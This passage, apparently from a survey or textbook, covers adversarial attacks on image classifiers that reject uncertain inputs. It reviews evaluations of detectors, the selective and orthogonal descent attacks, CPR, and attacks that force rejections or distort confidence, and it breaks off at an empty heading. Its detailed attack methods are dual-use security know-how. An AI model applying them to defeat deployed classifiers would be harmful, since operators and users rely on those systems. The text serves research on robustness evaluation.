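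The objective still doesn't contain θ, so minimizing it can produce a rejected image instead of an accepted error. Suppose θ is 0.2. One altered image has a true-class score of −0.9 and a best wrong-class score of 0.1, so Ω is −1.0, and the system rejects the image because both scores are below θ. Another has scores of −0.3 and 0.5, so Ω is −0.8, and the system accepts the wrong answer. Minimizing Ω therefore selects the first image. PGD on the cross-entropy can have the same problem. Subtracting the larger of s_y and θ from the best wrong-class score, as Laidlaw and Feizi did for a learned reject output, gives a quantity that is positive only for accepted errors.

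The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images in each of five runs and a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images. SecML's code tutorial *Deep Neural Rejection* sets this threshold on the same test images that it then attacks, which is fine for a demonstration, but a deployed system would need separate clean images. Sotgiu and colleagues present the results as security curves, which plot accuracy against perturbation size. If a curve levels off above zero even when very large perturbations are allowed, this suggests that the attack's search has failed.

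Without an attack, the undefended networks were slightly more accurate, since they rejected nothing. Under attack, both rejection methods did better than the undefended networks, and deep neural rejection did slightly better than neural rejection, which uses only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, neural rejection rejected more images than deep neural rejection at L2 budgets from 0.1 to 1 but was less accurate, because it made more errors on the images it accepted.

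Both methods rejected more images as the perturbation grew, until it was large enough to move the features into another class. The initial increase helps an attacker who wants to force rejections. The accuracy measure does not show this, because it counts every rejection of an altered image as correct.

A follow-up suggests that the first curves may have been too favourable. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks on deep neural rejection often got stuck inside the rejection region, where the gradient was close to zero because the RBF kernel flattens out far from its reference points. At a distance of 3 from a reference point, the slope of exp(−γd²) is about 0.0007 when γ = 1 but 0.24 when γ = 0.1. Crecchi and colleagues therefore took the gradient from a copy of the classifier with a smaller γ, much as BPDA replaces a step that has no useful derivative. The earlier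 attack didn't use this smoothing, so it may have missed accepted errors. Even with the smoothing, the rejection methods remained harder to attack than an undefended network.

*FADER* was mainly intended to make neural rejection faster. The support vector machine for neural rejection compared each CIFAR-10 image with 5,257 reference points. Crecchi and colleagues replaced it with a small network that learned where to place just 100 reference points and performed about as well on both clean and attacked images.

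### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using their own L2 attack. They considered the three attackers described earlier: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows it fully, and one who knows its design and training but not its parameters. Three of the detectors use a second network or an extra class. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which expresses data as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training data varies along each. Two use statistical tests, and two check whether the answer stays the same after randomly changing the network or blurring the image.

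The table lists average L2 distances, with the figure for an unprotected network first. A dash means that the combination had no separate test.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge | Attacker who knows only the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST: 98.5% detected | MNIST: 100% success, 2.05 → 2.26 | MNIST: 98% success |
| Second network on the pixels | MNIST: 98% detected | MNIST: 100% success, 2.05 → 2.31 | MNIST: 98% success |
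| Second network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, with 28% false rejections | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 | MNIST: 84% success, or 98% with larger changes |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: evaded | – |
| PCA to shrink the input | – | MNIST: easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network | – |
| PCA of inner layers | MNIST: first stage detects 62%, with 37% false rejections | – | – |
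| Test comparing two sets of images | Fails on both datasets | – | – |
| Density of features in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 | MNIST: succeeds at the same distance |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68 | MNIST: 90% success, or 98% with larger changes |
| Blurring | 80% of errors undone | No increase in distance | – |

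Several detectors looked strong only because their designers tested them against weak attacks. The network on inner layers caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack, but far fewer from the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade the detector. PCA of the image worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of the digits are almost always black and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker who leaves the relevant components unchanged avoids detection.

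To attack a classifier and a second network together, Carlini and Wagner joined them into one classifier with an extra class. If Z_D is the detector's logit, positive when it rejects, the logit of the extra class is

(Z_D + 1) × (the highest class logit).

Suppose the highest class logit is 4. The extra class wins with a logit of 6 if Z_D is 0.5, and loses with a logit of 2 if Z_D is −0.5. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier therefore has to evade the detector as well. The formula also keeps the objective close to linear, which makes it easier to choose the weight c that balances distance against success.

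The same construction failed against the dropout detector, which switches off random parts of the network and rejects the image if the answers differ. It still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them assigned to the target class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the defence. Dropout was still the most effective of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10, where it made the attacker move the image about five times as far, although the changes remained invisible.

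### One perturbation, two conditions

A more general way to attack a detector is to add its score to the classification loss. Suppose the attacker wants class t, L is the cross-entropy for that class, and the detector rejects when g is above zero. The attacker then minimises

L(x′) + λg(x′)

within the budget, where λ sets how much evading the detector counts. A poor choice of λ can make the search prefer an image that fails. Here are three altered images, with the total for three values of λ:

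| L | g | Result | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | −5.0 | Accepted, still classified correctly | 2.95 | 2.00 | **−2.00** |
| 0.30 | −0.1 | Accepted error | 0.30 | **0.28** | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | Rejected | **0.05** | 0.81 | 4.01 |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. The accepted error has the lowest total only when λ is between about 0.07 and 0.55, and the attacker doesn't know this range in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that λ also has to work for the whole search, from the clean image to the final one. Because neither function is convex, there may be no single value that does.

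They call the underlying failure "perturbation waste". In the top row, the attack has pushed the detector's score much further below zero than necessary, leaving too little of the perturbation budget to change the class. In the bottom row, it has raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong class more than necessary, while the detector still rejects the image.

### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

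Selective gradient descent avoids the weight λ by working on one condition at a time:

1. Check which class the classifier gives the current image.
2. If it isn't t, take a step that lowers L and ignore the detector.
3. If it is t, take a step that lowers g and ignore the classifier.
4. Move the image back within the budget if necessary, and repeat.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, in which case each step undoes much of the previous one. Orthogonal gradient descent follows the same procedure but first removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other.

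Suppose the gradient of L is a = (1, 0) and the gradient of g is b = (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their dot product is −0.8. A small step of size η against a lowers L by η but raises g by 0.8η. The part of a that lies along b is −0.8 × b = (0.64, −0.48), and removing it leaves

(1, 0) − (0.64, −0.48) = (0.36, 0.48).

The dot product of this vector with b is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so a small step against it leaves g unchanged. The step lowers L by only 0.36η, but it doesn't undo any progress against the detector. For a step against the detector, the same calculation gives (0, 0.6), which lowers g by 0.36η and leaves L unchanged. After one step of each kind, L and g have each fallen by 0.36η, compared with only 0.2η under selective descent.

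The formula printed in the paper doesn't give this result if read in the usual way. It subtracts proj_∇L ∇g from ∇L, and proj_u v normally means the part of v that lies along u. Here that part is (−0.8, 0), and subtracting it from (1, 0) gives (1.8, 0). A step against this vector raises g by 1.44η, which is worse than making no correction. Bryniarski and colleagues state that the result should be orthogonal to ∇g, as (0.36, 0.48) is. An implementation should therefore subtract the part of ∇L that lies along ∇g.

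The calculation holds only for small steps, since both gradients change as the image changes. An L∞ attack that keeps only the signs of the vector also loses the exact orthogonality.

### Four detectors that failed

Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four published detectors:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that gradient attacks should find easily. It rejects images whose internal activations resemble those the patterns produce.
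- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations for clean and adversarial images.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which first applies a wavelet transform to the image.
- The steganalysis detector uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

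Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. It succeeded only if the classifier gave that class and the detector accepted the image. The table shows success rates at a 5% false rejection rate. The budgets are in L∞, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Detector | Original paper, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
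| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | – | 100% |

The steganalysis test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. Neither attack is always better, so a tester should run both. Selective descent, for example, did far better against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget. Both were compared with the attacks in the original papers rather than with a carefully tuned λ, so the results show that the detectors were weak but not how much of the gain came from the new way of taking steps.

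Orthogonal descent still succeeded against the honeypot defence 93% of the time at ε = 0.01 when a stricter threshold made the defence reject half of all clean images, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives the figure as above 99.9%. The designers of the honeypot defence and of Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors.

The steganalysis result needs more caution because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of the original group of classifiers. They obtained gradients from a smooth approximation of the detector's pixel statistics. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the statistics but weaker evidence against the complete original system.

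### Training the detector on attacks against it

If a detector fails against attacks designed for it, an obvious response is to train it on those attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) did this with a method called RADAR in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They left the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy before any rejections stayed the same. They first trained detectors on ordinary PGD examples, then trained them further on batches of half clean images and half images produced by orthogonal descent against the current detector.

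Before the second stage, the detectors caught PGD examples almost perfectly but failed against orthogonal descent. With a false rejection rate of 5% and ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded an average of 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on both SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. After the second stage, it succeeded about 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost never on the other two.

These results seem to overstate the defense's robustness. When Lapid and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε, the attack generally succeeded more often at smaller budgets, with rates of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker with a large budget can always use a small perturbation, so true vulnerability can't fall as the budget grows. The search must therefore have missed successful attacks at the larger budgets. One possible cause is the step size of 0.03, which is almost half of the 16/255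 budget and may be too coarse.

Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss fell to zero within a few steps before the extra training but levelled off at a much higher value afterwards. They read this as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking could produce the same pattern. Tramèr's theorem, which links robust detection to robust classification at half the distance, is another reason to doubt such low attack success rates.

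*Learning to Verify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, reports much more modest results. Their detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the original. In each training step, the method searches for an image that the original assigns to a chosen wrong class and that the verifier also misclassifies. It then trains the verifier to give that image its true label. After training, the original classifier supplies the answer, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that answer too low a probability. If the original answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the rejection score is 0.9. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained network with a threshold on its confidence in another network's answer.

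Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector through its own score. The table shows the bypass rates (the share of successful attacks on the classifier that got past the detector) for an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Classifier confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Feature distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
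| Linear model on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes. The verifier is clearly better than the simple scores, although it still accepts more than half of the attacks. Nearly all the benefit comes from training on attacks. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, leaving out that training raised the share of attacks accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. The training attacks are also designed to resemble the target class in their internal features. Removing this step made the verifier less accurate on clean images but better at detection, lowering the share of attacks accepted on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%.

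Under an L2 attack with a budget of 3, the verifier accepted 95.6% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain part of this difference. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 1.74, so the L2 attacker had a larger budget than the attacker used in training. On a 96 × 96 image, the usual size in STL-10, the same change has a length of about 5.2, so a budget of 3 is comparatively small.

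A detector that uses a classifier's internal features normally stops working when someone replaces the classifier, because the new one has different features. In *GraphRectify*, the same researchers (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keep the part of the detector that compares features from four layers and train only a small adapter that makes the new classifier's features resemble the old ones. The old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one as a reference.

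They measure detection by AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GraphRectify's AUC averaged 0.877 over all the tests, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the training data for the new classifier, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 0.789 against GraphRectify's 0.764.

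All four attacks in these tests took the detector into account. They maximised the cross-entropy classification loss minus ln(1 + eʳ), where r is the detector's logit, and always gave both terms a weight of 1. If r is 2, evading the detector completely can add at most 2.13 to this objective. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, so raising it from 5 to 8 adds 3, even if the classifier already gets the image wrong. An attack can therefore waste perturbation on raising the cross-entropy further when it still needs to evade the detector.

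The results fit this explanation. GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 against single-step FGSM, 0.874 against PGD with 20 steps, and 0.912 against an attack with 100 steps. Longer attacks should do at least as well as a single step, and Athalye and colleagues list the reverse among the signs of gradient masking. Whether the cause is masking or the fixed weights, the longer attacks missed images that would have evaded the detector, so the reported AUC is probably too high. Selective and orthogonal descent would make a better test because they need no weights.

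## Rejecting inputs near a decision boundary, and attacks that force rejection

If an adversarial image only just crosses a decision boundary, another small change can move it back. A classifier can therefore search the area around an image before answering and reject the image if it finds a different prediction. This needs no separate detector, but it only works if most clean images lie well away from a boundary, which adversarial training helps to ensure. An attacker who wants rejections can easily cause them by moving images close enough to a boundary.

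### Rejecting by distance

Laidlaw and Feizi tried rejecting every image within a distance γ of a decision boundary as a baseline for CARL, their network with a reject output. In practice, they ran a PGD attack on each incoming image and rejected the image if the prediction changed.

Suppose the classifier labels an image correctly and the nearest boundary is at distance m. To cause an accepted error, the attacker has to move the image across a boundary and more than γ past it, which takes a change larger than m + γ. With a budget of ε, the attacker can do this only to images with m below ε − γ. But the classifier also rejects every clean image with m up to γ.

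Laidlaw and Feizi state this as a theorem. Let F(d) be the share of clean images that the classifier either gets wrong or gets right with a boundary closer than d. The share of clean images that are wrong or rejected is then F(γ), and the share that allow an accepted error is at most F(ε − γ). Increasing γ therefore raises the share that are wrong or rejected and lowers the bound on accepted errors.

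On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, setting γ to 4/255 makes both shares equal to F(4/255). The classifier rejected 30.1% of clean images and misclassified 7.0%, so F(4/255) is about 37.1%. PGD found accepted errors for 29.2% of images, so a better attack might have found somewhat more. Without rejection, PGD found errors for 50.9%. Setting γ to 8/255 reduced the share with accepted errors to 11.7%, but the classifier then rejected 47.7% of clean images. Few users would tolerate either rejection rate, so a practical version needs a much smaller γ.

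### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Chen and colleagues use such a version in a defence called CPR, short for consistent prediction-based rejection. It takes an adversarially trained classifier and adds a short search at test time:

1. Classify the incoming image x. Call the predicted class k.
2. Starting from x, take m steps of PGD that raise the cross-entropy loss for class k. After each step, move the image back to within a distance r of x if necessary.
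3. Classify the image where the search ends, T(x).
4. If the prediction is still k, accept x and return k. Otherwise reject x.

The distance r is the consistency radius. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN it was 0.0055 (about 1.4 grey levels), and the search took 10 steps of 0.001. On MNIST it was 0.1 (about 25 levels), with 20 steps of 0.01. Chen and colleagues chose the radius on held-out images so that CPR rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images, or 1% on MNIST. The search has no random start, so the same image always gets the same result.

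An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass per image. CPR needs m forward and m backward passes for the search, plus two forward passes for the predictions on x and T(x). With m = 10, that makes 12 forward and 10 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, CPR takes 32 times as long as the classifier alone.

In the linear example with two classes, a confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects everything within 0.22 of the boundary, exactly as CPR would with a radius of 0.22. The two rules differ in a deep network, where confidence can rise steeply beyond one part of the boundary and slowly beyond another. Multiplying all logits by 100 makes a confidence threshold almost useless, but it doesn't change any prediction, so every distance to the boundary stays the same. Large logits could still disable CPR if they make the gradient round to zero. The defender's PGD search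 would then stay where it started and find no other prediction, so CPR would accept the image.

### Errors that survive the defender's search

To get a misclassified image past CPR, an attacker needs one that the classifier assigns to the same wrong class before and after the defender's search. A minimum-distance attack such as DeepFool fails because the image it finds is just across the boundary from the true class. An attacker can succeed by pushing the image farther than r past the boundary, or by finding an image near a boundary that the defender's 10 steps miss.

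Chen and colleagues call attacks that seek accepted errors outer attacks, because they may use the whole budget ε. They used two, both with a separate search for every wrong class j. The high-confidence attack, which they also ran on CCAT, maximises

ln p_j(x′).

It relies on the idea that a short search is unlikely to overturn a very confident error. The consistent attack includes the defender's search in the objective:

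ln p_j(x′) + ln p_j(T(x′)).

The two can prefer different images. Here are two candidates for the same wrong class:

| p_j(x′) | p_j(T(x′)) | First objective | Second objective | CPR's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30, with the true class at 0.60 | −0.05 | −1.26 | Rejection |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.22 | −0.73 | Accepted error |

T has no formula that the attacker could differentiate, so the consistent attack uses BPDA, approximating T with the identity function when computing gradients. This approximation should be fairly good because the radius is so small that T(x′) is close to x′. But the attacker has to repeat the defender's search at every step, so each step takes about 12 times as much computation as an ordinary one on CIFAR-10.

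### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network with CPR had a robust accuracy, 1 − T(ε), of 60.7% under AutoAttack, 57.5% under the high-confidence attack and 57.4% under the consistent attack. AutoAttack, which ignores the rejection rule, overstates the robustness. The consistent attack, which includes the defender's search in its objective, broke only one more image than the high-confidence attack. On MNIST, where the radius is much larger, including the search lowered robust accuracy from 97.8% to 96.1%.

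The next table counts an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded. All figures are percentages.

| Network and rejection rule | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, none | 0.0 | 47.6 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0 | 50.0 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.6 | 56.7 | 17.1 |
| TRADES, none | 0.0 | 48.7 | 15.2 |
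| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6 | 50.0 | 15.1 |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6 | 57.1 | 21.9 |

If rejection counts as an error only for clean images, the total robust loss with adversarial training is 0.433 for CPR and 0.500 for the confidence threshold. At the doubled budget, the losses are 0.829 and 0.895. CPR's loss is still lower, but an attacker can cause errors on about five in six images.

The comparison with adversarial training slightly favours CPR, because the confidence threshold rejected more clean images. With TRADES, the two rules rejected the same share of clean images, and CPR still led by 7 percentage points at 8/255. This is fairly good evidence that searching around the image is better than using confidence alone for deciding what to reject, although it comes from single training runs of a small network.

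### Forcing CPR to reject

An attacker who wants CPR to reject an image has to make the defender's search succeed. Chen and colleagues call these inner attacks, because they look only within the smaller distance αε in which a rejection counts as an error. They tested three:

- The low-confidence attack minimises the highest class probability at x′. An image with low confidence is usually close to a boundary, so the defender's search will probably cross it.
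- The consistent low-confidence attack minimises the highest probability at both x′ and T(x′).
- The disagreement attack maximises ln p_j(x′) − ln p_j(T(x′)) for each class j, so that a class which is likely before the search becomes unlikely after it.

The highest probability is awkward to minimise because its gradient jumps whenever a different class becomes the most probable. The first two attacks therefore replace the highest logit with a smooth approximation, (1/τ) ln Σ exp(τzᵢ). For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 2.41 when τ = 1 and almost exactly 2 when τ = 100, the value both attacks used.

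The table shows the percentage of images that survived when errors included every rejection within the budget and every accepted error that the outer attacks had found. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and network, with CPR | Low confidence | Consistent low confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 50.9 | 12.3 | 65.8 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
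| SVHN, adversarial training | 42.6 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 51.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 45.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |

The disagreement attack was the weakest of the three on one MNIST network and the strongest on the other, so a tester who ran only one attack could badly misjudge the defence.

TRADES with CPR had a robust accuracy of 95.8% on MNIST when forced rejections did not count against it, but only 0.4% when they did. The distances to the decision boundary explain the drop. Without rejection, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 could make the same network misclassify every test image, so every image has a boundary within 0.4. If the attacker moves an image a distance of 0.3 towards the boundary, at most 0.1 is left, and CPR's own search covers that distance, so CPR rejects the image. By the same argument, the 12.3%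 of images that survived with adversarial training are probably ones on which either the attack or CPR's search fell short.

On CIFAR-10, the radius is small compared with the budget, and the damage is smaller too. Let m again be an image's distance from the boundary, now in grey levels. An attacker can cause an accepted error when m is below about 8 − 1.4 = 6.6, and can force a rejection within αε when m is below about 8α + 1.4. Forced rejections therefore affect no additional images until α reaches 0.65. The measured loss is consistent with these estimates, staying at 0.433 for every α₀ up to 0.2. CPR seldom adds an error by rejecting a slightly altered image, although an attacker with the whole budget can force many rejections.

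### Who gains from a rejection

Some attackers want the classifier to stop working. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an app store that scans every submission for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Someone who causes enough uncertain cases can fill the reviewers' queue and delay everyone's updates.

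Other attackers may force a rejection to reach the fallback, which is whatever handles rejected inputs. If the fallback is an older model that the attacker already knows how to fool, the attacker can carry out an evasion attack by forcing a rejection and then fooling the older model.

Lorenz and colleagues studied certifiers, which try to prove that no change within a given distance would alter the prediction. The classifier rejects the image if the proof fails. Both CPR and certifiers check for a nearby decision boundary, but CPR may accept an image because its search missed one, while a certifier may reject an image with no boundary nearby because its proof method is too crude. An attacker can't make a sound certifier give a false guarantee, but soundness doesn't ensure that the proof will succeed.

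In these attacks, the attacker plants a backdoor during training, a hidden reaction to a small white patch in the corner of the image. Without the attack, the certifier in one MNIST test could prove robustness to changes of 0.02 for 97.2% of images with the patch. With the attack, it could do so for 14.6%, while results for images without the patch barely changed. An evasion attacker can't interfere with training, but can move an image towards a decision boundary until the proof fails.

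Forcing a rejection can take a much smaller perturbation than causing an accepted error. In the linear example, it took less than a sixth of the distance. CCAT is a more extreme case. Chen and colleagues found that, for 99.3% of MNIST test images, it rejected some version of the image perturbed by at most 0.02, although the perturbation budget was 0.4.

For a change of that size, CCAT's training target gives the true class a probability of only about 0.55. CCAT's total robust loss rose sharply, from 0.252 when counting rejections within 0.004 (about one grey level) to 0.994 when counting those within 0.02. Adversarial training with CPR had a loss of 0.097 at 0.02.

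On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, CCAT's loss reached 1.000 when the loss counted rejections of images changed by at most a twentieth of the budget. A twentieth of the budget is 0.4 grey levels, a change that an ordinary image file with 256 levels can't store. An attacker who can feed unrounded pixel values to the classifier could make such a change, but one who has to upload an ordinary image file would have to change a pixel by at least one whole level.

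### Attacks that leave the prediction unchanged

A rejection rule depends on the classifier being less sure of its errors than of its correct answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack this ordering and leave the predictions alone. Their method, ACE, computes the gradient of the classifier's confidence κ in its own prediction and takes one step:

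x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓκ) if the prediction is right, and x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓκ) if it is wrong.

ACE lowers the model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in its wrong ones. If the step changes the predicted class, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the prediction, it returns the original image, so accuracy stays the same. The attack can work with tiny changes because it doesn't have to move any image across a decision boundary.

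Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with AURC, the error rate among accepted images averaged over all coverages. AURC is highest when the classifier is more confident in every error than in any correct answer. Everything it accepts is then wrong until coverage reaches its overall error rate e. At a higher coverage c, the error rate among accepted images is e/c, so the average over all coverages is e + e ln(1/e). The table compares this maximum with the white-box results on ImageNet, in per cent.

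| Network | Error rate | AURC, no attack | AURC, ε = 0.0005 | AURC, ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 55.8 |

At the larger budget, the attack on EfficientNetB0 did nearly as much damage as possible. If a user had accepted only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong.

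These perturbations are also smaller than an image file can normally store. A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels, and the average change for ResNet50 was about 0.6 levels. Larger changes also work, even without access to the target. ACE raised ResNet50's AURC to 45.7% with an average change of about 5 levels, using ten other ResNet50 networks to compute the gradient.

SelectiveNet, which learns when to reject, did no better. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. ACE raised that error rate to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, so accepting all of those errors would give a rate of 6.46/77.8 ≈ 8.3%. The attack had therefore pushed nearly all the errors into the accepted group. Targeting the softmax confidence worked slightly better than targeting SelectiveNet's own rejection score. Combining several networks helped a little, but standard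 adversarial training gave no significant protection.

These figures hold coverage fixed, as if the user moved the threshold after the attack. With a fixed threshold, the same attack forces the classifier to reject images it gets right and to accept images it already gets wrong. T(ε) reflects neither effect, because it doesn't penalize the forced rejections and already counts every image that the classifier gets wrong or rejects when clean.

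Galil and El-Yaniv argue that an operator who monitors accuracy would notice an ordinary evasion attack but not this one. They imagine a lender that grants only the loans its model is most confident about, and an attacker who wants to bankrupt it by getting it to approve people who will default. Their argument holds for accuracy, but the operator can also watch the rejection rate, which requires no true labels and would jump if many correct answers fell below a fixed threshold. ACE also requires the attacker to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a guide, or instead raising confidence in every approval and lowering it in every refusal.

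*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) defines two attacks that must leave the predicted class unchanged. The underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the probability of the predicted class and that of the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class. An attacker who only wants a rejection could let the predicted class change, since the classifier doesn't reveal the class of an image it rejects.

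On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack cut a ResNet-50 network's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, using an average of 74 queries per image and no gradients. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it cut the average from 0.980 to 0.591 with 198 queries. A rule that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.9 would presumably have rejected most of these signs.

Obadinma and colleagues conclude that lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Some of the difference is arithmetic. With two classes, going from 0.8 down to 0.7 takes a logit change of 0.54, while going up to 0.9 takes 0.81, about 1.5 times as much. Attacks on ResNet-50 took 6.5 queries to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it, which is the same ratio. Attacks on a vision transformer took 8.8 and 55.8, a far larger gap than the difference in logit changes would produce.

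Detectors were worse at catching these attacks than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on the distance between internal features had an AUC of 0.998 against an ordinary query attack but 0.902 against the underconfidence version. The AUC of another detector, which analyses frequencies, fell from 1.00 to 0.705.

The best defence overall in their tests was one they designed, which moves low confidence scores up into a narrower, higher range. It improves calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) but is unlikely to help a rejection rule. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, resetting the threshold to keep coverage the same gives the same rejections as before. With the old threshold, the classifier accepts more images, including ones it misclassifies.

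Training a network to keep its whole output stable looks more promising. The evidential method of Sournac and colleagues penalises changes in the logarithms of the network's Dirichlet parameters. They prove that if none of these logarithms changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a confidence of 0.9 could fall no lower than 0.74, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would still accept the image. However, the training doesn't guarantee any particular ρ, and their tests used attacks designed to cause misclassification, which give little information about forced rejections.

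### What the fallback adds to the cost

How much harm a forced rejection does depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that keep giving answers, but worse ones, from fallbacks that take more time or stop the service. If a is the share of inputs that the classifier rejects, the average usefulness and cost of the system are

u = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback,

c = c_model + a · c_fallback.

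The classifier runs on every input, so rejecting more inputs doesn't reduce the computation it needs. Suppose rejected images go to a second model that is 80% accurate, while the main classifier is right on 95% of the images it accepts. If an attacker raises the rejection rate from 10% to 50%, overall accuracy drops from 93.5% to 87.5%.

Human review keeps the answers good but takes far longer. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as an automated prediction. If one forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a reviewer takes 10 seconds, the average time per image rises from about 1 second at a rejection rate of 10% to about 5 seconds at 50%. CPR's search would add 0.3 seconds, which is small compared with the reviewer's time but would account for most of the total if the fallback were a second model.

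Averages understate the problem when reviewers have a fixed capacity. One person working eight hours at 10 seconds per image can check 2,880 images. If 20,000 images arrive each day and the classifier rejects 10% of them, the reviewer can check all 2,000 rejections. If the rejection rate stays above 14.4%, the queue grows every day. An attacker who can submit images needs to add only about 900 rejections a day to cause this. If the operator responds by lowering the rejection threshold, the attacker can more easily get misclassified images accepted.

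The formula for usefulness also assumes that the fallback does as well on attacked images as on others. A person will usually read a slightly altered image correctly, but a second model may not. Obadinma and colleagues made underconfident images for the vision transformer and gave them to ResNet-50, whose average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.780 with the query attack and to 0.729 with PGD. ResNet-50 was less affected than the vision transformer, but if it also has a rejection threshold, it will reject some of these images too, and they will go to a person.

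## Attacks that work without gradients

Many attackers can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs, so they can't compute its input gradient. Three families of attack work without this gradient.

| Family | What the attacker needs | Search step | Typical queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Class probabilities in the reply | Estimate the gradient from small changes, or keep random changes that help | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
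| Decision-based | Only the predicted class | Move along the edge of the misclassified region | Hundreds to more than 100,000 |
| Transfer | Another model for a similar task | Run a gradient attack on that model | None, or one per image tried |

A white-box attacker can use the score behind a rejection rule to guide the attack even on inputs the rule rejects, but a black-box attacker depends on what information the classifier returns when it outputs ⊥.

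### Searching with scores

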